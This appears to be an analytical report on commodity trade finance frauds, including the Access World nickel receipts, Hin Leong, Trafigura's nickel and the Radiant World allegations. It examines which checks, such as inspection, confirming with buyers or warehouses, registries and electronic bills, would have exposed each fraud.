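Calver (2022), the judge in the main case at London's High Court, found that Straits sent colour scans of its receipts to companies connected with two businessmen, Steven Kao and Wai Kwok Wong. The two men used the scans to forge "originals". Wong had already been to prison in China over fraudulent letters of credit for aluminium. Under the terms agreed in April 2016, Straits charged 0.3% of the metal's value for the first seven days and 0.035% for each day after that. For $10 million of nickel over 90 days,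 Straits would earn about $320,000 for sending a scan and keeping the real receipt.

In 2016 two of the companies, Come Harvest and Mega Wealth, delivered 92 forged receipts to the London broker ED&F Man Capital Markets. The broker paid about $284.5 million and sold 83 of the receipts on to the Australian bank ANZ for about $291 million. The deals were repos, which are sales that let the seller buy the metal back later. The French bank Natixis lost $32 million on 16 more forged receipts, which it bought through another broker, Marex.

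WFW's *Same paper in, same paper out* (2023), whose author acted for ANZ, counts more than 200 forgeries and over $326 million in five sets of deals between July 2015 and January 2017. Calver's findings suggest the fraud started earlier. He found that one of Kao's companies began selling nickel to Carlyle group funds in March 2015, and that the receipts it supplied were counterfeit.

### What the nickel lenders checked

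ED&F Man's staff checked that the seller had endorsed each receipt, compared the product, tonnage and brand with the contract, and compared the warehouse signatures with a list. The forged receipts passed every check because the forgers had copied the details from genuine ones. Software that made the same comparisons would also have accepted the forgeries.

The staff did not check the watermark, the authenticity sticker or the type of paper, because they understood that ANZ did so. According to WFW, ANZ was reassured by dealing with a well-known broker. ANZ paid on the day it received the receipts, sometimes in under an hour, so Calver concluded that any authenticity checks "would have been minimal".

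A forensic expert appointed jointly by the parties described the forged signatures as "fairly poor tracings or simulations". Genuine receipts were also supposed to be on special paper with an embossed logo and hidden security features. When a bank scans a paper receipt for its software to check, it loses most of this evidence, which includes some of the best evidence of forgery. A good signature-comparison tool might still have detected the tracing.

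Each receipt came with a genuine letter in which the warehouse confirmed that it would release the metal to whoever presented the original receipt, properly endorsed. This was true, but it did not help a lender whose receipt was forged. In the Court of Appeal judgment *E D & F Man Capital Markets Ltd v Steven Kai Shing Kao*, Males (2022) observes that the letters only described how such receipts work, but that they reassured both ED&F Man and ANZ.

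Some lenders also asked to see the metal. In July 2015, a hedge fund that Carlyle controlled asked for an independent surveyor to check the nickel listed on 11 receipts. The warehouse objected because its records named Straits as the owner. This objection could have ended the fraud 18 months earlier, but a Straits manager told the warehouse that the fund's people were "potential buyers" who wanted to confirm that the cargo was there. The warehouse agreed to show it to them. Calver had no doubt that the fund believed it owned the nickel it inspected, while the warehouse believed it was showing the metal to a possible customer.

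The fund asked for another check in February 2016, by the assayers Alex Stewart. Marex told Bermingham that it too had sent an inspection company, Alfred H Knight, to check the metal before its deals with Natixis. Weighing and testing the nickel could not show who owned it. The warehouse knew who owned it and had told Straits. But GTR's *Forged documents and misled banks* recounts that Straits several times dealt with the warehouse's queries in a way that kept this information from the lenders.

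### Asking the warehouse

Insurance Journal's *Metals Financing Fraud Lawsuits Reveal Risks of Relying on Paper Receipts* reports that Marex checked its receipts with the warehouse company, Access World, which said the digital copies for the first deals appeared genuine. For later deals, Marex had a courier fly paper receipts to Singapore, where Access World confirmed them. After the fraud came to light, Natixis brought the documents back, and they failed the check.

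Access World denied validating all the receipts, and Conventus Law (2020) says that Marex sent only PDF copies. HFW's *Warehouse receipts, fraud and attornment* (2019) explains that the court held Access World owed Marex a duty of care over two receipts that an Access World employee had confirmed as genuine. The court also found Access World negligent. So even the company that issues the receipts can mistake a forgery for one of its own.

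The mistake cost the warehouse very little. Marex owed Natixis $32 million, but Access World's standard terms capped what Marex could recover from the warehouse, and the judge took off a further 25% because Marex had itself been careless. Reuters' *Natixis succeeds against Marex in metals fraud case* gives the cap as €100,000 for each receipt and calculates that Marex could recover €1.2 million. Conventus Law gives it as €100,000 for each purchase contract. With five contracts, Marex would recover less than €400,000 after the 25% reduction. A lender that relies on a warehouse's assurance should find out the limit on the warehouse's liability.

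A lender could make a stronger check by handing its receipt to the warehouse, which would authenticate it, cancel it and issue a new one in the lender's name. Kao's representatives refused to allow this. They insisted on getting the same piece of paper back at the end of each deal, a condition they called "same paper in, same paper out".

Some banks took the refusal as a warning. In June 2016 Commonwealth Bank of Australia asked for the receipts to go back to the warehouse, and it withdrew when the companies refused. An ED&F Man executive who passed on a similar demand from a bank that month expected it to delay payment by a day or two. In May, an ANZ banker had suggested a safer arrangement in which a collateral manager keeps the original receipt and confirms each change of ownership to both sides. The client preferred to keep the existing arrangement, and ANZ continued with it.

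ED&F Man could have made two other checks without access to the metal. One was to find out who paid the warehouse's monthly rent. ED&F Man's contract with ANZ required it to pay, but it passed this duty on to Come Harvest and never checked who was paying. Straits was, as one would expect of the metal's owner. The other check was to read Come Harvest's accounts, which showed net assets of HK$1.78 million, or roughly US$230,000. Over the next five months ED&F Man sent Come Harvest as much as US$170 million. The executive in charge of the relationship told the court that he had only "glanced through" the accounts.

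### How the nickel fraud ended

Marex kept asking questions, and in January 2017 receipts it had received from Come Harvest failed Access World's authentication process. Nine of ED&F Man's receipts also failed. Of the 84 receipts ANZ held, 83 were forged. Access World directly exposed the fraud by checking the receipts' origin against its own records, which no other party could do.

The real nickel was in the warehouses throughout. Straits sold it between January and April 2017, after the forgeries had come to light.

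Recovering the money was slow, even after a win in court. The High Court ordered Straits, Kao and the companies to pay ED&F Man's full loss, less $1.8 million from earlier settlements, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *E D & F Man Capital Markets Limited v Come Harvest Holdings Limited* (2022). GTR reported at the time that those settlements were all ED&F Man had recovered in five years. A Hong Kong court later awarded ANZ almost $300 million, according to GTR's *ANZ wins almost US$300mn in damages over commodity finance fraud*. In February 2026, three of the companies ANZ had sued won permission to appeal on how a claimant must plead fraud.

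### When the warehouse takes part

Handing a receipt back to the warehouse protects a lender only if the warehouse is honest. Chen Xi, a Chinese aluminium trader, controlled several warehousing firms as well as trading houses. According to The Gulf Indians' *Fake inventories sold*, which reproduces a Bloomberg report, a court in Zhejiang province found that he, his colleagues and several warehouse managers duplicated receipts to support fake storage records. They sold stock that did not exist to more than 40 companies and promised to buy it back.

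The scheme ran from the end of 2017 to May 2022 and brought in 7.6 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, along with more than 2,000 tonnes of real ingots. Chen offered buyers annual returns of 7% to 14% and paid them 15% of the transaction value in advance as a guarantee. That deposit may have made the deals look safe, but it was small compared with the 6.8 billion yuan the buyers lost. The court sentenced Chen to life in prison.

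In this case the warehouse could have given a false confirmation by phone, and the receipts could have matched its records perfectly. To expose the fraud, someone independent had to count the metal and know how many other buyers had a claim on it.

GTR's *China aluminium fraud allegations suggest lessons not learned from Qingdao* describes two cases from 2022. In one, Ping An Trading found much less aluminium than it expected in a Guangdong warehouse. In the other, more than 20 companies came under suspicion of pledging the same metal several times. Aluminium had reached a record of about $3,500 a tonne in March and then fallen to a six-month low. Bhinder, the Singapore lawyer, told GTR that this fall and the Covid lockdowns might have led creditors to call on their collateral. He suspects that much double financing stays hidden until an outside event makes lenders call on theirs.

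This is plausible, and the salad oil fraud ended in a similar way. While prices rise, a borrower can repay one lender by borrowing more from another, so no lender needs to collect the goods. When prices fall, several lenders may try to collect goods from the same warehouse in the same week.

### Stones in an exchange's warehouse

Metal on the London Metal Exchange (LME) should be safer than metal on an ordinary warehouse receipt. The exchange approves the warehouses. A central electronic register records each warrant, the document that entitles its holder to a particular lot of metal, so forging a paper copy would not work.

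In March 2023 the London Metal Exchange announced that nine nickel warrants, covering 54 tonnes, did not meet its contract terms. Bags that should have held nickel briquettes held stones. According to press reports, the bags were in an Access World warehouse in Rotterdam, and JP Morgan owned the warrants. The problem was discovered because bags leaving the warehouse had the wrong weight. It is unclear when the stones got into the bags, or whether anyone at the warehouse knew.

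The exchange cancelled the warrants and told its licensed warehouses to inspect all the bagged nickel they held on warrant, at least by weighing it. It also delayed resuming nickel trading during Asian hours by a week. The affected metal was 0.14% of the exchange's nickel stock, and the inspections found no other cases.

The warrants were authentic and the register correctly showed who held them, so they would have passed checks of both agreement and origin. Weighing the bags was enough to test whether the documents described the goods truthfully. The problem turned out to be small, which is reassuring about the exchange's warehouses, but the exchange could only establish that by sending people to weigh the bags.

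### Not looking, and looking badly

McKesson's nonexistent drugs and the stones in Rotterdam went undetected because nobody inspected the goods. An ordinary inspection requiring little skill would have exposed either fraud. Both cases support the simplest argument for physical inspection, that some frauds are so large any honest visitor would notice them.

A lender that measures inspection by counting visits would have more trouble spotting the salad oil and Carlyle nickel frauds. Inspectors went to Bayonne regularly, and a surveyor probably saw the right nickel in Malaysia, so a report on inspection coverage would list both as inspected goods.

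At Bayonne, the borrower could predict the inspection, which was not thorough enough. It also had too little effect on lending, since receipts were still issued after a specific warning about water. In Malaysia, the surveyor may well have done the job properly, but the fund needed to know whether it owned the nickel, and a surveyor could only confirm that the nickel existed. A lender can avoid this mistake by deciding before the visit which statement in the documents the inspector should test, and by having the warehouse tell it directly who the goods are held for.

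None of the six frauds came to light through a discrepancy between the borrower's documents, so better document examination, by a clerk or a program, would probably not have exposed them sooner. Some other software checks might have helped, such as comparing Allied's oil with national statistics or Come Harvest's borrowing with its balance sheet, because these use evidence from outside the trade documents.

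Six exposed frauds cannot show how common fraud is or how often inspection prevents it. If a trader pledges the same metal twice and repays both banks, neither bank has a reason to sue. The nickel scheme was similar in its early stages. According to WFW, much of the money from later lenders went to pay off earlier deals, which concealed the forged receipts in them. If Kao and Wong had also found the money to repay the last lenders, probably nobody would have examined any of the receipts.

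Successful checks are almost as hard to see. Commonwealth Bank's refusal is public only because ED&F Man later sued and its emails came out in court. There is no count of the loans that other banks turned down after a warehouse visit, or of the borrowers who stayed honest because they expected a visit.

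## Frauds with shipments and invoices, and what exposed them

A lender can send someone to a warehouse on any working day, but it can't inspect a cargo at sea for weeks, and there may be nothing physical to inspect behind an invoice. Four cases since 2020 involve shipments or invoices. A court has convicted the founder of the company in the oldest case, while the allegations in the newest are still unproven and the company denies them.

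### Oil that Hin Leong had already sold

Hin Leong Trading, one of Asia's largest independent oil traders, owed more than 20 banks over $3.5 billion when it asked a Singapore court for protection in April 2020. Its founder, Lim Oon Kuin, admitted in a sworn statement that he had hidden about $800 million of losses on oil futures. He also admitted that the company had sold oil it had pledged to its banks.

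The PwC accountants who took over Hin Leong reported that the company had overstated its assets by at least $3 billion, including about $2.2 billion that customers supposedly owed and $800 million of missing oil. Hin Leong had used forged bills of lading and had raised money on more oil than its cargoes contained. One criminal charge against its founder, Lim Oon Kuin, concerned a forged certificate, supposedly from an oil terminal, for the transfer of more than a million barrels of gasoil to a buyer.

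Banks that finance oil trades are used to lending without a bill of lading. A tanker often arrives before the original bills have passed through every trader and bank in the chain, so the seller collects its money with a letter of indemnity, a promise to hand over the bills later and cover any loss in the meantime. UniCredit paid Glencore about $37 million on these terms for oil that Hin Leong had sold to Glencore and was buying back. UniCredit sued Glencore for deceit, but the Singapore courts dismissed the claim.

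Asking the carrier would have been a weaker check than usual because Lim's family owned Ocean Tankers, the shipping company that carried much of the oil. The family also had a large stake in a terminal where Hin Leong stored it. A surveyor for the lenders could have measured the oil and compared it with all their claims to it, which would have found about a quarter of the $3 billion. Finding the rest required asking the customers whether they owed the money.

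Shortly before the collapse, HSBC advanced about $112 million on two fictitious sales, one to China Aviation Oil and one to Unipec. Both supposed buyers had offices in Singapore, and a call to either, at a number HSBC had found for itself, would probably have exposed the fraud. In 2024 the trial judge convicted Lim of cheating the bank and instigating forgery, and sentenced him to seventeen and a half years in prison.

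Oil fell from more than $60 a barrel in January 2020 to less than $30 in March, banks became nervous about lending to oil traders, and Hin Leong ran out of cash. Lim then confessed to losses that went back years, which no check had exposed.

### Nickel that turned out to be steel

In February 2023 Trafigura, one of the world's largest commodity traders, announced that it might lose $577 million on nickel. It had bought more than 1,000 containers from companies connected with the businessman Prateek Gupta and had paid based on the documents while the containers were in transit. In late 2022 it began having containers opened and found that they held cheaper material, such as carbon steel, instead of nickel.

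Trafigura accused the companies of fraud and sued in London. Global Trade Review's *Trader accused by Trafigura loses second bid to avoid payment to TransAsia* puts the sum at about $500 million and reports that Gupta and the companies deny fraud. Gupta argued in his defence that members of Trafigura's staff had proposed the arrangement and knew the cargoes were not the nickel described. Trafigura rejected this.

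If Trafigura's account is right, opening a few containers before paying would have ended the scheme early. If Gupta's is right, the people who could order an inspection already knew what was in the containers, so inspection would have helped only if someone outside the trading desk had chosen which ones to open.

Inspecting the containers would have cost little compared with their value on paper, roughly half a million dollars each. A handheld X-ray analyser can tell nickel from steel in about a minute. Weighing was enough to find the stones in the London Metal Exchange's nickel bags, but it might not have worked here, because a seller can load steel until the weight is right.

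### Chrome ore from Karachi

In 2024, containers shipped from Karachi as chrome ore, the source of the chromium in stainless steel, turned out to hold soil and stones. The documents included inspection certificates that were reportedly forged.

Because the seller presents the certificate, a forger who has read the letter of credit can make the certificate show exactly the tonnage and chromium content that the bank will look for.

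The bank could have asked the inspection company directly whether it had issued the certificate. Opening the container doors would also have exposed the fraud, probably without a laboratory test, because chrome ore is denser than soil and stones. In a 20-foot container, 25 tonnes of loose chrome ore lies about 70 centimetres deep, while the same weight of soil and stones comes to well over a metre.

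The forgeries can also distort measures of how much inspection takes place. A bank that counts an inspection whenever its files contain a certificate would have recorded these containers as fully inspected. Its figure for inspection coverage is useful only if it excludes certificates that the inspection company has not confirmed.

### The allegations against Radiant World

Radiant World, a Singapore-based trader, says it handled more than 80 million tonnes of iron ore a year. Several lenders and Glencore, its former trading partner, accuse it of raising money with fabricated invoices, contracts and emails. The company denies wrongdoing and blames Glencore for its troubles. No court has made a final finding.

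Pinkesh Nahar founded Radiant World in 2003, and it stayed fairly small until this decade (Atkins, *Radiant World*, 2026). Most of the alleged fabrication dates from 2026. The most complete public figure for the sums at stake is US$870 million in exposure across six lenders (The Business Times, *Radiant World table shows six lenders with US$870 million exposure*, 2026).

The lenders mostly bought receivables that large trading houses such as Glencore or Vitol supposedly owed. Mizuho, a Japanese bank, bought five for $95.5 million, or about $19 million each. At an assumed price of $100 a tonne, $19 million buys 190,000 tonnes of iron ore, about what one large bulk carrier holds. Neither the trading houses' names nor the amounts would have looked strange.

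The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo was the first lender known to have gone to the police. It had agreed in June 2024 to buy receivables from Radiant World. In April 2026 the trader told the bank that one buyer was having difficulty paying certain invoices, and offered to pay them itself. Intesa doubted the explanation because the buyer was a large global company that had just reported strong profits.

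The bank then contacted all the buyers named on its invoices. According to the Singapore judgment that Atkins (2026) summarises in *Intesa Sanpaolo suspected Radiant invoices before Mizuho, Deutsche Bank*, the buyers were "substantially unanimous" in replying that they had no record of the invoices. On 7 May, at most five weeks after hearing the explanation it did not believe, Intesa reported a suspected fraud to the Singapore police. In August it demanded $126.1 million from Radiant World over invoices that Cargill, Vitol and Glencore supposedly owed.

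Mizuho signed its own facility with Radiant World on 11 June, 35 days after Intesa's report to the police, and bought the five receivables soon after. The report was confidential, and banks have legal and commercial reasons not to share such suspicions.

On 31 July Bloomberg reported that Glencore, Vitol and Cargill had stopped doing business with Radiant World over alleged fake invoices. Mizuho and Deutsche Bank started to investigate only after that report. Deutsche had been financing the trader's receivables since 2021 and held invoices for $113.8 million. Vitol told the bank that it had no record of the six invoices it supposedly owed.

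The buyers gave the banks much the same answer, but Intesa got it almost three months before the others began asking. It had noticed that its customer's account conflicted with the buyer's published results. Deutsche's case also suggests that asking once, at the start of a relationship, is not enough. If most of the fabrication began in 2026, as alleged, a check on the first invoices in 2021 might well have found nothing wrong.

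### An email from "Glencore"

Mizuho received a confirmation that Glencore would pay. *Mizuho claims Radiant World faked Glencore emails* (Atkins, 2026) describes a court filing in which Mizuho gives its account of what happened. That account is the most useful part of the case for anyone designing checks.

After the Bloomberg report, Radiant World emailed Glencore, copying in Mizuho, to ask it to confirm that it would pay for the iron ore. Radiant World then sent Mizuho what appeared to be Glencore's reply, confirming payment. Mizuho's staff wondered why Glencore had not copied the bank into the reply, and wrote to Glencore directly to thank it for the email.

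Glencore replied that it had never received Radiant World's message and had no record of the receivables. It later told the bank that, by its analysis, the emails "were generated fraudulently". Radiant World denies wrongdoing, and a court has yet to rule. If the bank's account is accurate, a thank-you note exposed a fraud that the earlier correspondence had not revealed.

The difference was who controlled the exchange. A forwarded email is another document supplied by the borrower, and anyone who can fake an invoice can also fake an email that matches it, so the match is not evidence that the debt exists. Being copied in adds little, because an address line does not prove that a message arrived. Technical checks on the sender may not help either, because a forwarded message often contains only the original text, without the delivery records that software would use to trace it.

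Many documents that lenders file as confirmations also come from the borrower, such as an acknowledgement signed by the buyer but collected by the borrower, or a surveyor's report that the borrower emailed. A phone call is no better if the number came from the borrower's invoice. A fund owned by Jefferies, the American investment bank, alleges that Radiant World's falsified papers included notices of assignment, the letters used to tell a buyer to pay the lender instead of the seller.

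A program that checks documents can make this worse if it treats such a message as independent evidence for the invoice. It should give the message almost no weight unless the lender initiated the contact, using an address it found without the borrower's help.

Comparing invoices across banks would not expose an invented invoice that the borrower uses only once, because it has no duplicate. Tan (2026), in *Commodity-finance risks back in focus amid Radiant World scrutiny*, reports that digital tools have made duplicate financing easier to spot in Singapore but that fake invoices remain "notoriously difficult" to detect.

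### When the buyer's answer is worth having

Buyers, like warehouse companies, can give false or mistaken confirmations, and Glencore has a stake in this dispute. It says it has found evidence of falsified documents in its name, and it also faces a $2 billion suit, according to Claims Journal's *Glencore Faces $2 Billion Suit as It Alleges Radiant World Fraud* (2026). Its word alone might be weak evidence, but Vitol gave Deutsche a similar answer about different invoices, and nearly every buyer Intesa contacted said the same, so a mistake in one company's records would not explain these answers.

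Asking other debtors on Radiant World's books to confirm what they owe would be less useful. Its Singapore company declared more than $1 billion of assets, almost all of it money owed by customers, and some of the largest debtors were related companies, as Atkins (2026) reports in *Radiant World placed in interim judicial management*. A related company may well confirm whatever the borrower wants. A trading firm registered at a shared office in the emirate of Ajman supposedly owed another $76 million, according to The Straits Times' *Obscure UAE firms hold key to Radiant World's US$1 billion in assets* (2026). The debt may still be real, but a lender would need to find out who runs the firm before relying on its reply.

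Physical inspection could have checked very little, because the only other significant current asset in the declaration was $33.5 million of iron ore, about 3% of the total. Even inspecting a ship full of ore would not have shown whether Glencore had agreed to buy it.

Some lenders have also made the check harder by offering silent invoice finance, in which the seller need not tell the buyer that a bank has advanced money on the invoice. Sellers like this because it keeps their borrowing private, but it makes it awkward for the bank to ask the buyer anything. Mizuho's loan to Radiant World was not silent, so confidentiality was no obstacle to asking Glencore in June.

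Mizuho stopped new silent invoice lending across the Asia-Pacific region from 23 September to 23 November while it tried to confirm with buyers that the invoices it had already financed were legitimate. *Mizuho froze some commodity financing after Radiant World fallout* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the usual volume at $200 million to $300 million a week, so the bank held back perhaps $1.7 billion to $2.6 billion of new credit over the two months. The pause affected clients such as BP and Trafigura, which had nothing to do with the allegations. Checking invoices a few at a time would presumably have cost the bank less than checking the whole book at once.

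### Where the Radiant World case stands

On 27 August the Jefferies fund obtained a worldwide freezing order against two Radiant World companies, the Hong Kong trader Sapphire Minmetals, and their founders. In September a London judge tightened the order, finding a "real risk" that Radiant World, Nahar and Sapphire had not properly disclosed their assets. Radiant World had reported holding $10,000 in cash, down from $200 million a year earlier (Atkins, 2026, *Jefferies fund doubts veracity of Radiant World's US$1bn in receivables*).

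On 24 September, a Singapore judge, Kristy Tan, appointed interim managers from KPMG to run the main Singapore company. She wrote of a "prima facie pattern of fraudulent conduct" by its management and asked the managers to investigate the extent of any fraud. AsiaOne's *Singapore High Court judge tasks interim managers with probing suspected fraud* (2026) notes that this assessment was preliminary. Radiant World had argued that it was solvent and did not need outside managers.

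The Straits Times reported in *Radiant World misses salary payments for employees in September* (2026) that by 5 October some Radiant World employees in Singapore, China and Europe had not received their September wages, and that KPMG had begun arranging interviews with staff. The trade finance platform Incomlend, which had sued for $31.7 million, has since filed to withdraw its claim. In early December Radiant World still denied wrongdoing.

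### The ten cases together

The table combines these four cases with the six frauds on stored goods.

| Case | Question that would have caught it | What exposed it | Type of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKesson and Robbins, 1938 | Truth or origin | The treasurer looked into forged credit reports | Insider's suspicion |
| Salad oil, 1963 | Truth | Oil prices fell and the borrower went bankrupt | Price fall and default |
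| Qingdao, 2014 | Origin for fake receipts, truth for repeated pledges | An investigation at the port | Investigation |
| Access World receipts, 2017 | Origin | The warehouse company rejected the receipts | Direct confirmation |
| Chen Xi's aluminium, 2022 | Truth | Lenders found metal missing | Inspection |
| London Metal Exchange nickel, 2023 | Truth | Bags had the wrong weight | Inspection |
| Hin Leong, 2020 | Origin for forged documents, truth for missing oil and false debts | Oil prices fell, cash ran out and the founder confessed | Price fall and default |
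| Trafigura's nickel, 2022–23 | Truth | Containers held other metal | Inspection |
| Karachi chrome ore, 2024 | Truth for the cargo, origin for the certificates | Containers held soil and stones | Inspection |
| Radiant World, 2026 (alleged) | Truth for the invoices, origin for the emails | Buyers had no record of the debts | Direct confirmation |

Inspection exposed four of the ten frauds, direct confirmation exposed two, and a price fall followed by default exposed two. An insider exposed one, and an investigation at a port exposed the other. No outside tip exposed any of them. The one clear tip, an anonymous call about water in the salad oil tanks, came three years before the collapse and did not stop the lending.

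These counts depend on some debatable choices. Falling aluminium prices may have prompted the lenders in the Chen Xi case to inspect their metal. Counting that case as a price fall would give three inspections and three price falls. For Mizuho and Deutsche, a Bloomberg story came before the calls to buyers, so one could reasonably give it part of the credit in the Radiant World row.

Ten cases would be too few to estimate how often inspection exposes trade finance fraud, even if every case were labelled correctly. If they were a random sample of all such frauds, a count of four in ten would give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The sample is also far from random, because the cases are large, mostly recent and heavily weighted towards metals and Asia, and they leave out every fraud in which the lenders got their money back.

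The choice of cases also biases the table against document examination. No row lists "Do the documents agree?" as the question that would have caught the fraud. But when a clumsy forger presents an invoice that contradicts the bill of lading, an examiner refuses it and the matter usually ends there, so the attempt does not become a famous fraud. The table therefore shows only that some very large frauds can get past a comparison of documents, not that the comparison is useless.

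The list also can't show that inspection works better than direct confirmation. That would require knowing how often lenders used each check, on what kinds of deal, and how often it missed a problem. In at least three of the four cases that inspection exposed, someone had already paid for the goods, so the inspection came too late to prevent the loss. A lender can still use the list by asking, for each of the ten rows, which of its current checks would have stopped the payment.

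## Checks that go outside the documents

An outside check uses evidence other than the documents the borrower presented. For the aluminium, the lender could send a surveyor to weigh the ingots, phone the shipping line, search a registry of financed deals or track the ship. Few of these checks have a published price, and none rules out every way of losing the $30 million.

### Counting, weighing and testing

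A surveyor inspecting stored metal usually starts by counting the bundles and comparing the lot numbers on the metal with those on the warehouse receipt. The surveyor needs access to the middle of each stack, because a hollow stack looks the same as a solid one from the aisle. The surveyor then weighs some bundles, preferably on a scale that the warehouse does not control. To test purity, the surveyor drills into a few ingots and sends the drillings to a laboratory for assay.

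The count, the weighing and the assay check the documents only against the goods the surveyor examined. If warehouse staff choose which bundles to bring out, the surveyor may see the only good ones in the building. Even a random sample can miss a small fraud. If a surveyor opens 5 of the 400 containers at random, the chance of finding slag is 97% when half the containers hold it, but about 5% when only four do.

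To measure oil in a tank, the surveyor lowers a weighted tape, reads the depth and converts it to a volume using a table made for that tank. Oil expands as it warms, so a 10°C error in the temperature reading changes the calculated amount of diesel by nearly 1%. A paste on the end of the tape changes colour where it touches water, and samples from several depths show whether the liquid is the same all the way down.

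With a bulk cargo such as iron ore, it is easier to weigh the ship than the cargo. In a draught survey, the surveyor reads how deep the hull sits at the bow, middle and stern, on both sides, before and after loading. After corrections for fuel, ballast and the density of the water, the difference between the two sets of readings gives the weight of the cargo. Surveyors usually put the error at about 0.5% in good conditions. On 190,000 tonnes of ore that is 950 tonnes, worth $95,000 at $100 a tonne.

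A draught survey is much less useful for a container, which shares the ship with thousands of others. *A 5,500 pound weight typed in for 39 containers* (Rojas, 2026) describes a data-entry error that hid more than 900 tons aboard a large container ship. The extra weight changed the draught by only 3 inches, within the crew's permitted tolerance. That much aluminium would be worth roughly $2.5 million.

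The most detailed public example of a late but thorough inspection is PwC's at Hin Leong, the failed Singapore oil trader. PwC independently counted the stock and contacted barges and ships. According to Basquill, it found inventory worth $212 million, compared with $1.278 billion in the previous year's audited accounts. One bank had bought about 240,000 tonnes that were supposedly in seven tanks. PwC found 133,000 tonnes there and at least three parties with competing claims. Measuring the tanks revealed the shortage, but PwC needed the lenders' paperwork to discover the competing claims.

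### Control of the warehouse

A surveyor's report starts to go out of date when the surveyor leaves. A collateral manager keeps its own staff and locks at the storage site, or in a fenced part of it, which gives the lender continuing evidence that the metal is there and makes it harder for the borrower to pledge it again.

But the lender now depends on the manager's honesty. The South China Morning Post's *Doubts raised over China's new warehouse rules* quotes a Chinese industry standard, drafted after the Qingdao fraud, that lists collusion between borrowers and collateral managers among the industry's problems. It also mentions borrowers who sold the collateral by force, which a manager may be unable to prevent even when the goods are locked up.

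A cheaper option is a direct acknowledgement (attornment), in which the warehouse operator tells the lender in writing that it now holds particular lots for the lender. This confirms the origin of the receipt and shows who owns the metal according to the warehouse's records. The wording matters, since the warehouse's genuine letters in the Access World nickel fraud did not protect holders of forged receipts. A useful acknowledgement names the lender, lists the lots and states whether the warehouse knows of any other claim on them.

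A warehouse can sign an acknowledgement without anyone counting the metal, and a dishonest warehouse can sign one for metal that does not exist. A lender that has never dealt with the warehouse also needs an independent count.

### Asking the buyer and the carrier

To confirm an invoice, the lender finds the buyer's accounts department without the borrower's help and asks how much the buyer owes. This works better than asking the buyer to confirm $19 million, because the employee has to look up the amount. The lender should also ask whether the goods arrived, whether the buyer disputes the debt, and whether anyone else has told the buyer to pay them instead. If someone has, the borrower may have financed the same invoice twice.

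Asking buyers to confirm invoices tests both where an invoice came from and whether its contents are true, and costs little more than staff time. Intesa learned this way that buyers had no record of the invoices it held from Radiant World. The check fails if the buyer is colluding with the borrower, and a buyer that confirms a debt may still be unable to pay it.

Singapore's code of practice for commodity lenders regulated by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) relies heavily on this kind of contact. Under its principles, a lender that takes over a debt should make sure the borrower's customer is notified. In one example of good practice from the Association of Banks in Singapore, the trader gives its original invoices to the lender, which forwards them to the buyer. An invented invoice would then reach the company that supposedly owes the money.

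The code also covers letters of indemnity, which oil traders use when the bill of lading has not arrived. It suggests that the lender get a copy of the missing bill and the right to demand payment from the supplier if the original does not arrive within a set time. The trader would also promise not to raise other money on the same goods without the lender's consent. That promise gives the lender a legal claim after a fraud but no evidence that one is under way.

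Lenders should apply the code "in a risk proportionate manner", and its examples are neither binding nor a checklist. MAS may consider the code when supervising a bank, but a supervisor who is told only that the bank complies with it learns little about which checks took place.

A carrier can confirm whether it issued a bill of lading, on what date and for which containers, and whether it has released the cargo. It generally cannot confirm what is inside a sealed container. The owners of the trader Hin Leong also controlled its carrier. PwC examined 22 bills of lading and found that Hin Leong's staff had signed 16 of them. In 12 cases the ship carried less than half the stated quantity.

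Penningtons' *Trade finance in Singapore* describes a service, launched in February 2025, that automates this check for banks in Singapore. It verifies bills of lading in real time against shipping companies' records and data on ship movements, replacing the bank's calls and emails. A match with the shipping company's own record is as good as a phone call, and probably better, since the borrower can't supply a false phone number. A match with ship movements is much weaker evidence, because a forger can look up where a ship was and write a bill to fit. The value of the service therefore depends on how many shipping companies join, the first of which was Ocean Network Express.

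### Examining the borrower's books

In a field examination, staff from the lender or a firm it hires spend several days at the borrower's offices. They trace a sample of invoices back to orders and delivery records, compare the stock ledger with a test count, and look for old invoices that the borrower has reissued as new.

Tracing the cash may be the most useful check. If Vitol has supposedly been paying a trader's invoices for two years, the trader's bank statements should show payments from Vitol. Money from an unknown company, or from the trader's own affiliate, needs an explanation. The examiner should get the statements directly from the bank, because the trader could forge them. This can expose a long-running fraud that no check on a single invoice would catch.

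A field examination tests whether the borrower's records as a whole are true, but the borrower holds most of the evidence and usually knows when the examiners are coming. It also can't detect a fraud that starts the following month. Under the Singapore code, lenders should get independent verification of what a trader tells them where they judge it necessary, so each lender decides how often to send someone to check.

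### Registries of financed deals

A registry lets lenders find out whether they are financing the same deal while keeping their customers' files private from one another. Singapore's Trade Finance Registry opened in June 2023. When a company applies for finance, a participating bank searches the registry for an earlier loan against the same trade, and the bank can register its own loan there. Penningtons reports 18,000 queries since the launch but does not say how many found a duplicate or how many loans the banks then refused.

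A registry is well suited to catching double financing, but it contains only what its members enter. If the trader raises money on the ingots in Singapore and again from a fund that does not use the registry, the search will find nothing. It may also find nothing if one bank registers a warehouse receipt, another registers an invoice for the same metal, and the system cannot link the two.

Penningtons suggests that the registry also helps banks validate that trades are genuine. That seems too generous, since an invented invoice will pass the search, and staff who treat "no match" as "genuine" will trust the invoice more than they should.

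### Electronic bills and receipts

With an electronic bill of lading or warehouse receipt, a secure system records who holds the document and transfers control from one party to the next. Any copy the previous holder keeps carries no right to the goods. This solves the problem of forged originals seen in the Access World nickel fraud. It also reduces the need for letters of indemnity, since an electronic bill can reach the buyer before the ship does.

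In GTR's *Singapore authorities seek end to paper-based trade finance after fraud scandals*, the Singapore minister Tharman Shanmugaratnam argues for replacing paper partly because it is more susceptible to fraud. Electronic data also avoids scanning errors. Participants at a Trade Treasury Payments roundtable said software that reads scanned documents is 70–80% accurate at best, and called it an interim solution.

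An electronic document is strong evidence of who issued it, but what it says can still be false, as it was in the London Metal Exchange's electronic warrants for the bags of stones. A dishonest warehouse could also issue two valid receipts for the same stack of metal, each with a single holder.

### Tracking ships and photographing stockpiles

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed by radio, and commercial services collect the signals. A bank can use this data to check whether the ship was in port on the date of the bill of lading and whether it sailed to the stated destination. MAS expects banks to use such checks to verify that shipments are authentic. According to Linklaters, MAS also saw room for banks to follow the whole voyage more closely.

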